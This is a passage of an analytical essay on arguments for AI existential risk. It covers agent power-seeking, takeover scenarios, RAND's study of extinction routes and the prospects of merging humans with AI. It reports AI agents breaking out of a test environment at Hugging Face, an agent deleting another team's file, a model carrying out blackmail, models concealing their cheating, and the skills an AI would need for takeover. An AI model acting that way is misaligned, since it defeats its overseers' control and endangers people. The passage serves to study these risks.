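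The restraint Thorstad relies on is conscience, which need not weaken as an AI becomes more capable but helps only if the AI has one. That makes premise 4 depend heavily on premise 3. He thinks language models give some grounds for hope. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave the right moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act, since the model that Kutasov and colleagues tested recognised its plan as blackmail and went ahead anyway.

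### Tools and agents

Gallow also mentions, but sets aside, the doubt that a superintelligent machine would want anything at all. Machines already play chess and direct air traffic, and most of them have desires only in a figurative sense, so a more intelligent machine might not have real desires either.

A superintelligent AI could seek power without wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program defends its king because it chooses moves by their consequences, but its plans cover only the board, so it does not defend its power cable. An AI has a reason to gain power if its plans cover the outside world and extend far enough ahead for that power to be useful. A program that translates a page and then stops does not meet these conditions.

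Companies are deliberately building AI agents that can finish long jobs without supervision, because these are worth far more than agents that need constant instructions. Such an agent needs accounts, computing power and permission to act, so it already has a little power and may need more to finish its job.

Part of the objection still holds, because an agent can work on a long task without having a lasting goal. Bostrom applies the argument about survival to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent with a two-day job has a reason to keep its access for those two days, after which it may start on something unrelated. The reason to keep access is stronger if a company gives its agents open-ended work, such as running a business, or a memory that carries aims from one job to the next.

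### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and observers disagree about what this shows. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) treats the break-in as a system escaping its makers' control. But in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames poor oversight and an enclosure that was "leaky and horribly designed", and calls such incidents totally preventable.

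In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the break-in as a way to cheat on the test. If he is right, the agents sought access because it would help them score well, which is a small-scale example of roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

LeCun's account is compatible with this, because instrumental convergence is a claim about how agents pursue whatever goals they have, including goals people gave them. He may also be right that better engineering would have kept the agents in, but premise 4 is about whether such a system would try to get out, whether or not people can contain it. How far the behaviour would extend beyond this test is still disputed. The test was about attacking software, and OpenAI had turned off the model's usual safeguards, so a break-in was close to what the agents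 were supposed to do, and they may only have misjudged where the exercise ended.

Researchers could find out by changing the conditions, in a properly sealed copy of the environment:

| Change | If the agents misjudged the limits | If they seek power as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Set a task unrelated to security, in which outside access would help | They stay inside | They try to get out |
| State plainly that outside systems are off limits | They stop | Some continue, especially if they expect nobody to notice |

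In Gray Swan's tests, an agent deleted another team's file though nobody had asked it to attack anything, which supports the view that agents will take what helps them finish a task. But the best models in the same tests hardly ever cheated, which suggests that developers can train much of this tendency away, at least where little is at stake.

In a different experiment, researchers could test whether an agent seeks power for its own sake by making outside access useless for its task. An agent that seeks access only as a means to complete the task should then ignore it.

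To address Gallow's and Thorstad's objections, researchers would need to measure how much access an agent takes beyond what its task requires, and whether it gives up that access afterwards. An agent that takes the answers and leaves is seeking power only in a limited sense. Keeping the access in case a later task needed it would be much closer to what Bostrom predicted.

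## Could it defeat humanity, and would everyone die?

Premise 5 is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and that people would then die or lose control for good. It combines three questions that can have different answers: whether AI systems could overpower humanity, whether they could kill everyone, and whether they would have a reason to.

### Could AI systems overpower humanity?

Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, thinks that an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, lists them:

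- Hacking, which would let the AI take over computers and move from one system to another.
- Persuasion, which would let it manipulate people into acting on its behalf.
- Concealing its thoughts from people, which Irving says is increasingly common in the newest and most capable models.
- Planning and coordination between agents, which would make a group of them far more effective.

Irving says companies already train their models for skills very close to these. Early forms of these skills exist. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and most of the models the AI Security Institute caught cheating did not admit it. But breaking into one company's systems is much easier than defeating governments, which would have their own AI systems for defence.

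Carlsmith's argument is about more capable machines than Irving's. According to a forum *Summary* of his report, these machines would outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. Irving's list also leaves out physical work. Until robots could do it, an AI with the four skills on Irving's list would have to trick people into building and moving things for it, or pay them to do so.

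Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict who would win such a contest without predicting how. In chess, for example, a person playing the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, uses Go to show how quickly the balance can change. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence to surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability too.

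In chess and Go, though, both players start on nearly equal terms. An ordinary player can beat a chess program that starts with only its king and a few pawns. So the forecast depends on how far better thinking can make up for fewer resources, and nobody knows how far that is for a superintelligence in the real world. The best Go program also learned by playing millions of games against itself, and no AI can practice conquering the Earth that way.

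In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to human extinction. He has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its explanation weak. In his view, people who predict doom are imagining a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work.

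Josh Marshall partly agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, writing that most AI insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who prepared the invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret, sidelining his policy and military advisers. His plan failed because he needed to know who would fight back and who would collaborate, and he could not learn that by thinking harder on his own.

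An AI that had hacked into its opponents' communications would know much more than Putin did, but it still could not be sure how billions of frightened people would react to something that had never happened before. Marcus is therefore right that anyone who claims "the smarter side wins" still has to explain how. But the lack of a published plan is only weak evidence that no workable plan exists. A superintelligent AI might think of one that people can't, and anyone who found a convincing plan would have good reason not to publish it.

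A takeover also would not have to begin with a war. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that are already in charge of weapons and much of the economy. In the chess comparison, those systems would start with most of the pieces. Marcus's denial is partly about timing, since he accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually.

### How many chances would people have to stop it?

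The most detailed argument that humans would keep the advantage is the checkpoints argument, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put forward in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They point out that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. None of these fits current AI, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables.

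They concede that a superintelligence might decide humans were a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without people. Until then, it would have as much reason to preserve humanity as humans have to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They expect full automation to take a long time because robots improve much more slowly than software. Each major step would give people a chance to intervene, and so would any government's attempt to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

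The comparison with plants offers limited comfort, because people need plants but still clear forests and keep the crops they want. An AI that still needed human workers could seize power and make people work for it, as many conquerors have done. It would then have a reason to keep useful workers alive, but no reason to leave them in charge. Dependence on humans is therefore a much better protection against extinction than against takeover.

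Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that manipulates people into doing its physical work. They suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That would help against crude attempts, but an AI with money could hire people for ordinary jobs and would need to deceive them only about who was paying them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 paper by Torben Swoboda and other philosophers that assesses the checkpoints argument, distinguishes two routes to extinction. In one, AI causes mass death through accidents or malicious use, for instance by making weapons of mass destruction easier to build. This requires neither a fully automated economy nor a superintelligence, so many of the checkpoints would never arise.

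In the other, an AI pursues its own goals. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct that case, the AI resists shutdown and can anticipate and counter people's attempts to stop it, so regaining control would be virtually impossible. If that is right, the only checkpoints that matter are those people reach while the AI is still too weak to resist.

People would have to recognise an early checkpoint when they reached it, and an AI that could conceal its thoughts would give them little warning. They would also have to stop while the system was profitable and seemed harmless, even though rivals might not stop. The argument is still a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen suddenly in today's economy, because a takeover requires many steps. It is less reassuring about a world that has spent twenty years automating itself because each step was profitable.

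### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Marshall's complaint that insiders don't know the relevant fields does not apply to RAND. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He was sceptical of the danger, and his two teammates were an engineer and a mathematician.

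They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Then they tried to prove it wrong. They ignored disasters that left survivors, however terrible, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusions on the three threats they examined:

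| Threat | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too dispersed |
| Engineered disease | Possible; likelihood unknown | Isolated communities would survive |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Manufacturing on an enormous scale, in secret |

Even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. According to Vermeer, they could not produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, or irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease is harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.99995 percent of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. The team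 thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but many communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report says this scenario might refute the team's hypothesis. It also warns that a hostile actor might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

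Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to keep running without humans, since it would have to go on hunting for survivors after society collapsed.

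Irving's list overlaps with RAND's on persuasion and concealment, and hacking might give an AI some control over physical systems. But Irving lists only skills, while RAND also requires a motive and the means to survive without human maintainers. An AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, because power stations and data centres would soon fail without staff.

That obstacle may not last. According to a separate RAND report, combining human-level AI with advanced robots could increase the risks to national security, although the benefits of such robots will probably outweigh the risks. Vermeer himself considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

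*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods that RAND chose. This is a fair criticism, because the original hypothesis covered any tool an AI might have, and three cases cannot establish a claim that broad. But one reader fairly asked why the reply did not offer a fourth method. RAND's work is good evidence that known methods would rarely kill everyone, even if someone used them for that purpose. It is much weaker evidence about technology that only a superintelligence could invent.

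### Would it have a reason to?

Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. But many people who expect extinction expect it as a side effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's observation that humans are made of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more around them. It also quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who thought it more likely that a machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else.

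People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. If an AI kept building factories and power plants regardless of those needs, people would eventually run out of places to live. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this the most likely outcome of rushing into superintelligence. RAND's finding does not contradict that claim, because Vermeer's team studied an AI attacking a world that humans still run, while this scenario involves an AI that already controls enough industry to transform the planet.

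Optimists reply that such an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect sunlight anywhere in the solar system could do without the Earth's share. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that the small size of the loss is not a reason for the AI to accept it. He compared the Earth's sunlight to $77, which was about the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest men. A stranger can't expect Arnault to hand over $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

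Both sides therefore agree that, in the long run, the AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. They disagree about whether it would care about people at all. If it cared even slightly and had no competing reason, it would accept that small loss. Slight concern for people is a much easier goal for developers than full alignment, and the experiments on training make it seem well within reach. But the AI might care about the wrong thing. It could value something that resembles human life and keep people in a form, or under conditions, that they would never choose. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their web page that most of the unlikely scenarios they discuss would still be catastrophically bad for humanity.

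An AI would also have to give up much more to leave people alone early on. Until it could build in space, it would have to share the Earth with people, who use nearly half of the habitable land for farming. They might also try to switch it off or build a rival superintelligence. This gives even an indifferent AI a reason to act against them. It could kill them, or it could confine them to a small area and feed them efficiently. An AI that cared slightly about people would probably confine them, in which case humanity would survive but permanently lose control.

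Another argument for survival comes from trade. Since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century, economists have taught that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Each has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up less of something else. Suppose that an AI's robot and a person can each spend a day either building machines or cleaning solar panels:

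| Worker | Machines built in a day | Panels cleaned in a day | Machines given up per clean panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but it builds ten fewer machines for every panel it cleans. If the AI gives the person five machines to clean a panel instead, it ends up with five more machines than if the robot had cleaned it. The person ends the day with five machines instead of the one they could have built alone. Both sides gain, and some bargain like this exists whenever the numbers in the last column differ.

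The wage can never exceed ten machines, though, because the AI would then do better to send the robot. Suppose the land needed to feed one person for a day could instead power a factory that makes 50 machines. A day's food then costs 50 machines, since nobody will grow it for less than the land would otherwise earn. Even at the highest possible wage, a day's work buys only a fifth of a day's food, so the person starves despite gaining from trade.

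Something similar happened to horses. They could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work was often worth less than their upkeep. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

In this example, anyone who owned the land could live very well by renting it to the AI. So people with property could survive even if nobody needed their work, as long as the AI respected their ownership. But an AI strong enough to take the land would not need to rent it, unless it cared about people or feared that another power would punish the theft.

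### Why takeover and extinction need separate estimates

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND is that conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The same proportion of today's world population would be about one million deaths, thousands of times fewer than extinction requires. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

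The example makes conquest look too easy. German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands and could occupy the country after it surrendered, and an AI would need some equivalent. Other peoples have kept fighting after much heavier losses. But the Dutch had allies abroad who freed them five years later, and if AI systems took over the whole world, there would be no one outside their control to do that.

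Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. Even if a disaster spreads and attempts to stop it fail, an argument for extinction must still explain why scattered people could not adapt and survive. People could also lose control permanently without a disaster, if they gradually hand over decisions to AI and can never take them back.

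Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent, and the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 50 percent. That gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by this route. If they lower the second figure to 10 percent because of RAND's study and how little an AI would give up by sparing people, the chance of extinction falls to 2 percent. The chance of takeover is still 20 percent, and so is the chance of an existential catastrophe if no takeover could ever be undone. Better protection against pandemics might likewise reduce the chance of extinction without making a takeover much less likely. Irving's estimate of one half is the chance that everyone dies, so it can't be compared directly with someone else's estimate of the chance of takeover.

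## Merging human minds with AI

Premise 6 is that neither merging with AI nor human institutions would prevent a catastrophe in time. Many optimists reject the claim about merging because they expect people to become part of superintelligence, so that humans and machines would no longer be rivals.

### Four futures for humans

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers asks what place humans could have in a world that contains superintelligence, and finds four possibilities:

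- Extinction.
- Isolation, in which people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority, in which they share a world and people are the lesser party.
- Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

He prefers integration, mainly because of problems with the other options. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run enormously faster than human minds, and it threatens to make human lives much less significant. He finds inferiority more attractive if the machines care about human happiness above all else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

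This argument is about which future to want and gives no reason to expect it. Chalmers thinks people might become superintelligent before any separate machine does, or might do so later with help from machines designed to value human enhancement. If the machines come first, people can safely merge with them only after someone has solved alignment, so merging could not be how people avoid catastrophe.

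### Tools, implants and uploading

People use the word "merging" for three quite different technologies, and progress in one says little about the others.

The mildest form of merging is the use of tools. Vinge called this intelligence amplification and thought it a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building an AI from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a Ph.D. and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. People can stop using a tool, and it leaves their brains as they were.

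A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes an implant with fine threads that a robot sews into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software works out which movement the person intends and turns it into a command, such as moving a cursor. The implant lets the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, control a computer but adds nothing to his reasoning, so Vance exaggerates in *The Merge* by describing him as having AI fused into his brain.

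Uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind on a computer. In one version Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and run a simulation of it. In another, tiny devices learn to imitate the neurons and replace them one at a time. Nobody can do either to a human. But Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. If he is right, implants could only be a temporary step for them.

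### The case for merging

Vinge hoped that amplification would be a safer path to the Singularity because people would take part in it. After reviewing the options, he admitted he was sure only that they deserved consideration.

Ray Kurzweil is far more confident. According to R&D World, he predicts in both *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that humans and machines will merge by 2045, and he expects this to expand intelligence a millionfold. He imagines microscopic robots that would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to external computers, where part of a person's thinking would take place.

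The slowness of speech and writing bothers Musk, according to a review cited by Bownds (2025). He calls this the "bandwidth problem" and fears that people will fall behind even a friendly AI unless they can exchange information with it much faster.

Sam Altman argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, an image Musk had already used in 2014. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* notes that Altman thought the merge inevitable, and argues for it on political grounds, because stopping AI instead would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. But Altman thought the merge had already begun with smartphones and might consist of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. A merge that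 loose may well be inevitable, but it would not remove the conflict he was worried about.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build brain-computer interfaces that connect to neurons with "molecules instead of electrodes". In January 2026, OpenAI invested in the company's first funding round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), presents such interfaces as a more natural way to use AI and does not claim that they would protect anyone from AI.

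As an answer to premise 6, the case for merging needs four claims:

- The joined system keeps pace with AI systems that have no human in them.
- It keeps human values.
- It arrives before a separate superintelligence does.
- The people who join survive the change.

The first three claims are essential, but someone who would be content for human values to live on in other minds does not need the last one.

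### How fast can a person communicate?

Musk assumes that the brain has far more to express than the mouth and fingers can deliver. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and found that people do almost everything at around 10 bits per second. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) For example, an expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

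Finger speed does not seem to limit this rate. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors memorise a scrambled cube before solving it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with almost no movement.

Vinge wrote that direct links into the brain seemed feasible at low rates, and that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. He did not suggest that this would be enough to keep up with a machine. His figure is still well above what people achieve today:

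| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | about 2 |
| Best of three implant users in 2017 | 3.7 |
| Expert typing by hand | 10 |
| Fastest Neuralink users, moving a cursor | over 10 |
| Speech | 39 |
| Vinge's link for stroke patients | 100 |
| Implants in two sheep | 202 and 230 |
| Computer | about 1,000,000,000 |

These numbers come from different kinds of test, so small differences between them mean little. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the typist with an implant reached 22 words a minute, or about 2 bits per second at one bit per character. The 2017 result is from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's own figures, which put an ordinary mouse at 8 to 10 bits per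 second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a mouse reached only 5 or 6 bits per second, and a device that needs no surgery reached less than half a bit per second.

The figure of 200 bits per second from the sheep trial by the implant maker Paradromics (2026) measures how much the electrodes picked up about sounds the animals were hearing, not how fast the sheep expressed anything. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, warns against confusing these two quantities. More electrodes give a clearer signal with fewer errors, which matters a great deal to a paralysed person, but they don't help anyone decide faster what to say next. Markus Meister told Scientific American that a brain link would let Musk communicate no faster than a telephone does. Even Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer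 Interfaces*, written for Paradromics, accepts that human behaviour seems to stay below 50 bits per second.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, dispute the limit of 10 bits per second. They think it holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the brain's neurons. Jiang also acknowledges that the brain may contain a faster, unmeasured stream of plans. But the exact limit hardly matters for keeping pace with AI. *Living Together* (2017) estimates that a computer communicates at about a billion bits per second. If an implant let people express information a hundred times faster than they do now, they would still be a million times slower than a computer.

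Getting information into the brain faces similar obstacles. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second. Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only with an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He thought adding new pathways to an adult brain would be harder still. Jiang doubts that anyone could download a skill such as playing the piano, because one pianist's brain activity would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas would be easier to transfer.

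A defender of merging can reply that a few bits of information are often enough. A general can move an army with one short order because the officers know how to carry it out. But a machine given such a short order has to do nearly all the thinking and infer what the person meant, so the alignment problem remains. People already give orders to AI agents by keyboard, and an implant would only make that a little more convenient.

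### A fixed advantage in a race

Kurzweil's version avoids this difficulty because his machines would take part in a person's thinking, not just carry out orders. But the merged human minds would still have to keep up with AI systems that continue to improve.

Suppose a person and an AI are equally capable, and an implant then doubles the person's ability. The advantage is gone as soon as the AI's ability has doubled too. In general, an implant that multiplies ability by k gives a lead that lasts log₂(k) doublings. The length of the software tasks AI can complete, which doubles every 131 days, isn't a measure of ability as a whole, but it gives a rough idea of how long each lead would last:

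| Implant multiplies ability by | Lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 131 days |
| 10 | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 7 years |

Even Kurzweil's millionfold expansion would buy about seven years, and less in an intelligence explosion.

The artificial part of a joined mind can also improve, so its advantage need not stay fixed, but the biological part limits how fast the whole can work. If the human brain does 10 hours of a 100-hour job and the machine does the other 90, making the machine a thousand times faster still leaves a job of just over 10 hours. An AI that did all the work at the machine's new speed would finish in six minutes. The joined mind can catch up only by giving the brain less and less to do.

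So a merged mind can keep pace with AI if its human part shrinks almost to nothing, or if the person moves entirely onto a computer. It could also keep pace if governments stopped anyone from building AI without a human in it, but then much of the protection would come from the ban.

### Whose values would a joined mind have?

People who favour merging assume that the human supplies the goals and the machine supplies the ability, so the interface has to convey those goals correctly. OpenAI expects to use AI to interpret what the person intends, because brain signals are limited and noisy. Some of the intentions the interface conveys will therefore be the AI's guesses.

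Jiang points out that a word can be active in someone's brain without being what they want to say. They may be reading it, imagining it or trying not to say it. A person can stay in control by confirming each message before it is sent, but this takes time. An interface can save time by predicting the message, but the more it relies on prediction, the less of the message the person chooses. Confirming each message therefore protects human values but makes the merged mind slower than its rivals.

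A link to a misaligned AI would be worse than no link. As implants improve, Jiang expects them to detect fatigue, emotion, attention and actions the person is only considering. An AI with that information would be much better at persuasion, one of the skills on Irving's list. It could tell when someone was about to switch it off, perhaps before they had decided to. If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the AI might get a person's approval by changing what the person wants. Present implants do not give an AI this access, because they mostly read movement signals and their software has a narrow function. The danger would grow with bandwidth, which Musk and Altman want to increase, so alignment has to come before a close merger.

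Vinge found merging frightening even if it works and the joined mind has exactly the values of the person in it. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. He thought that a creature built from scratch might be much kinder. If Pinker and LeCun are right that the wish to dominate also comes from evolution, merging would give superhuman power to a few humans who may have that wish, while a machine might lack it.

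Vinge's fear is most justified if only a few people can merge with AI at first, which seems likely if the operation is expensive. Kurzweil would answer that new technologies start out expensive and then spread, as mobile phones did. But unlike early phone buyers, the first superintelligent people might have the power to stop everyone else from getting the technology, and the rest of humanity would depend on their goodwill.

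### Implants and AI in 2026

Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024. Popular Science reports that only 10 to 15 percent of its electrodes were working by the second operation, and that 39 percent were working in the second patient. By November 2026, Neuralink had more than 30 participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company said that month that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the late stage that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The implant remains experimental and does not cure paralysis. China may be ahead. Live in the Future reports that China's regulator approved an implant for people with spinal cord injuries in March 2026.

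All these devices are designed to restore abilities in patients that other people already have. From 2017 to 2026, the best rates for moving a cursor rose less than threefold, from 3.7 to a little over 10 bits per second. In two of those years, the length of the tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete grew about 180-fold. The two figures measure different things, and progress in implants may be slowing because they have nearly reached the speed of an ordinary hand. But keeping pace with AI would require far exceeding that speed, and no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

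Musk has forecast that implants will soon beat the old records by orders of magnitude, and OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research. It may well do so, because AI can design devices and decode signals faster, but surgeons still have to operate and doctors still have to follow patients for months or years to see whether the implants are safe and keep working. If developing the technology for merging requires much more powerful AI, people will have to get through the arrival of that AI without merging.

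Kurzweil's own predictions leave a gap between the arrival of human-level AI and people merging with it. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, the first connections to the brain in the 2030s, and the full merger by 2045. On that schedule, people would live for some years beside machines at least as capable as themselves with no close link to them. Merging can't be a reason for optimism about that period, though he has other reasons.

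### Would the person survive?

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who replace their brains with something better may unknowingly end their lives. Kurzweil considers a person a pattern of information, which can continue in new material as a river's shape continues in new water. Schneider objects that a computer could run the same pattern twice. The two copies would lead separate lives, so they can't both be the original person, and nothing in the pattern determines which of them is. She adds that a radical enhancement changes the pattern, so even if Kurzweil is right about what a person is, someone who becomes vastly more intelligent might not survive the change.

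Chalmers takes the worry about copies seriously. He imagines that a man called Dave uploads his mind to a computer and his brain stays intact. The natural view is that Dave is still the man with the brain, and the mind in the computer is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn the copy into Dave.

His answer is to replace the brain gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After 100 months, none of the biological brain remains. Dave never behaves any differently, and if each month's replacement leaves him the same person, then the mind at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some small part killed him, or that he died gradually without anyone noticing. Ordinary ageing also replaces much of the brain's matter, and few people think that this replacement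 kills them.

Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. If it disappeared during the replacement, it would have to vanish all at once when some tiny part was replaced, or fade while Dave kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious would say that it would fade, and no instrument could settle the matter, since Dave would behave the same either way.

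Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but says he would hesitate before sudden uploading. Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive such procedures. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death in the case of a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. When Chalmers and David Bourget asked about uploading itself in 2020, 28 percent leaned towards survival and 54 percent towards death.

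Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement depends on each new part doing exactly what the old one did. It can therefore show that Dave survives as an ordinary human on a computer, but merging is supposed to make him far more capable. Schneider's point about altering the pattern applies to that further change. Chalmers's method might still work if the growth were also gradual, since a four-year-old turns into a very different adult and nobody thinks the child has died. But people in a race with AI would not have time to grow gradually. Vinge saw the same difficulty in immortality, because a mind that grows for long enough may feel little fellowship with the person it began as.

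### Enhancing people first

Some of the most cautious writers also favour making people more intelligent. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI and has proposed using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that the people who eventually work on superintelligence are better able to align it. Chalmers's list of maxims begins with a similar idea, that we should build on human minds first if possible.

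This plan differs from Musk's mostly in its order, but the order removes several objections to merging. If AI isn't rapidly improving, a fixed advantage is useful, because researchers twice as capable as today's only have to solve a problem that stays as hard as it was. They would not need a link to an AI that might be misaligned, and modest gains raise few doubts about whether they are still the same people. They would start with human values, though Vinge's fear of an elite still applies in a milder form.

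People with enhanced intelligence could also build dangerous AI sooner, if they chose to or if the halt failed. Research on uploading might teach engineers enough about the brain to build an AI that resembles it, long before anyone could copy a particular person. Bostrom discussed that danger in his 2014 book.

The plan is also slow. Bostrom estimated in his book that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and the child would need twenty years or more to grow up and learn the subject. Drugs, gene therapy or implants for adults might work sooner, but none has yet produced a large gain in a healthy person. Enhancing people first therefore depends on governments holding back AI companies, possibly for decades.

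## Human-AI teams and AI inside human institutions

People already join with AI in two ways that don't involve changing the brain. They work with it as a team, with each side supplying what the other lacks, and they bind it into the markets, laws and organisations that already keep peace between strangers. If either arrangement kept working as AI became far more capable, premise 6 would be false and nobody would need an implant.

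### When human-computer teams won at chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost to Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. With computers, he only drew 3–3, because they cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

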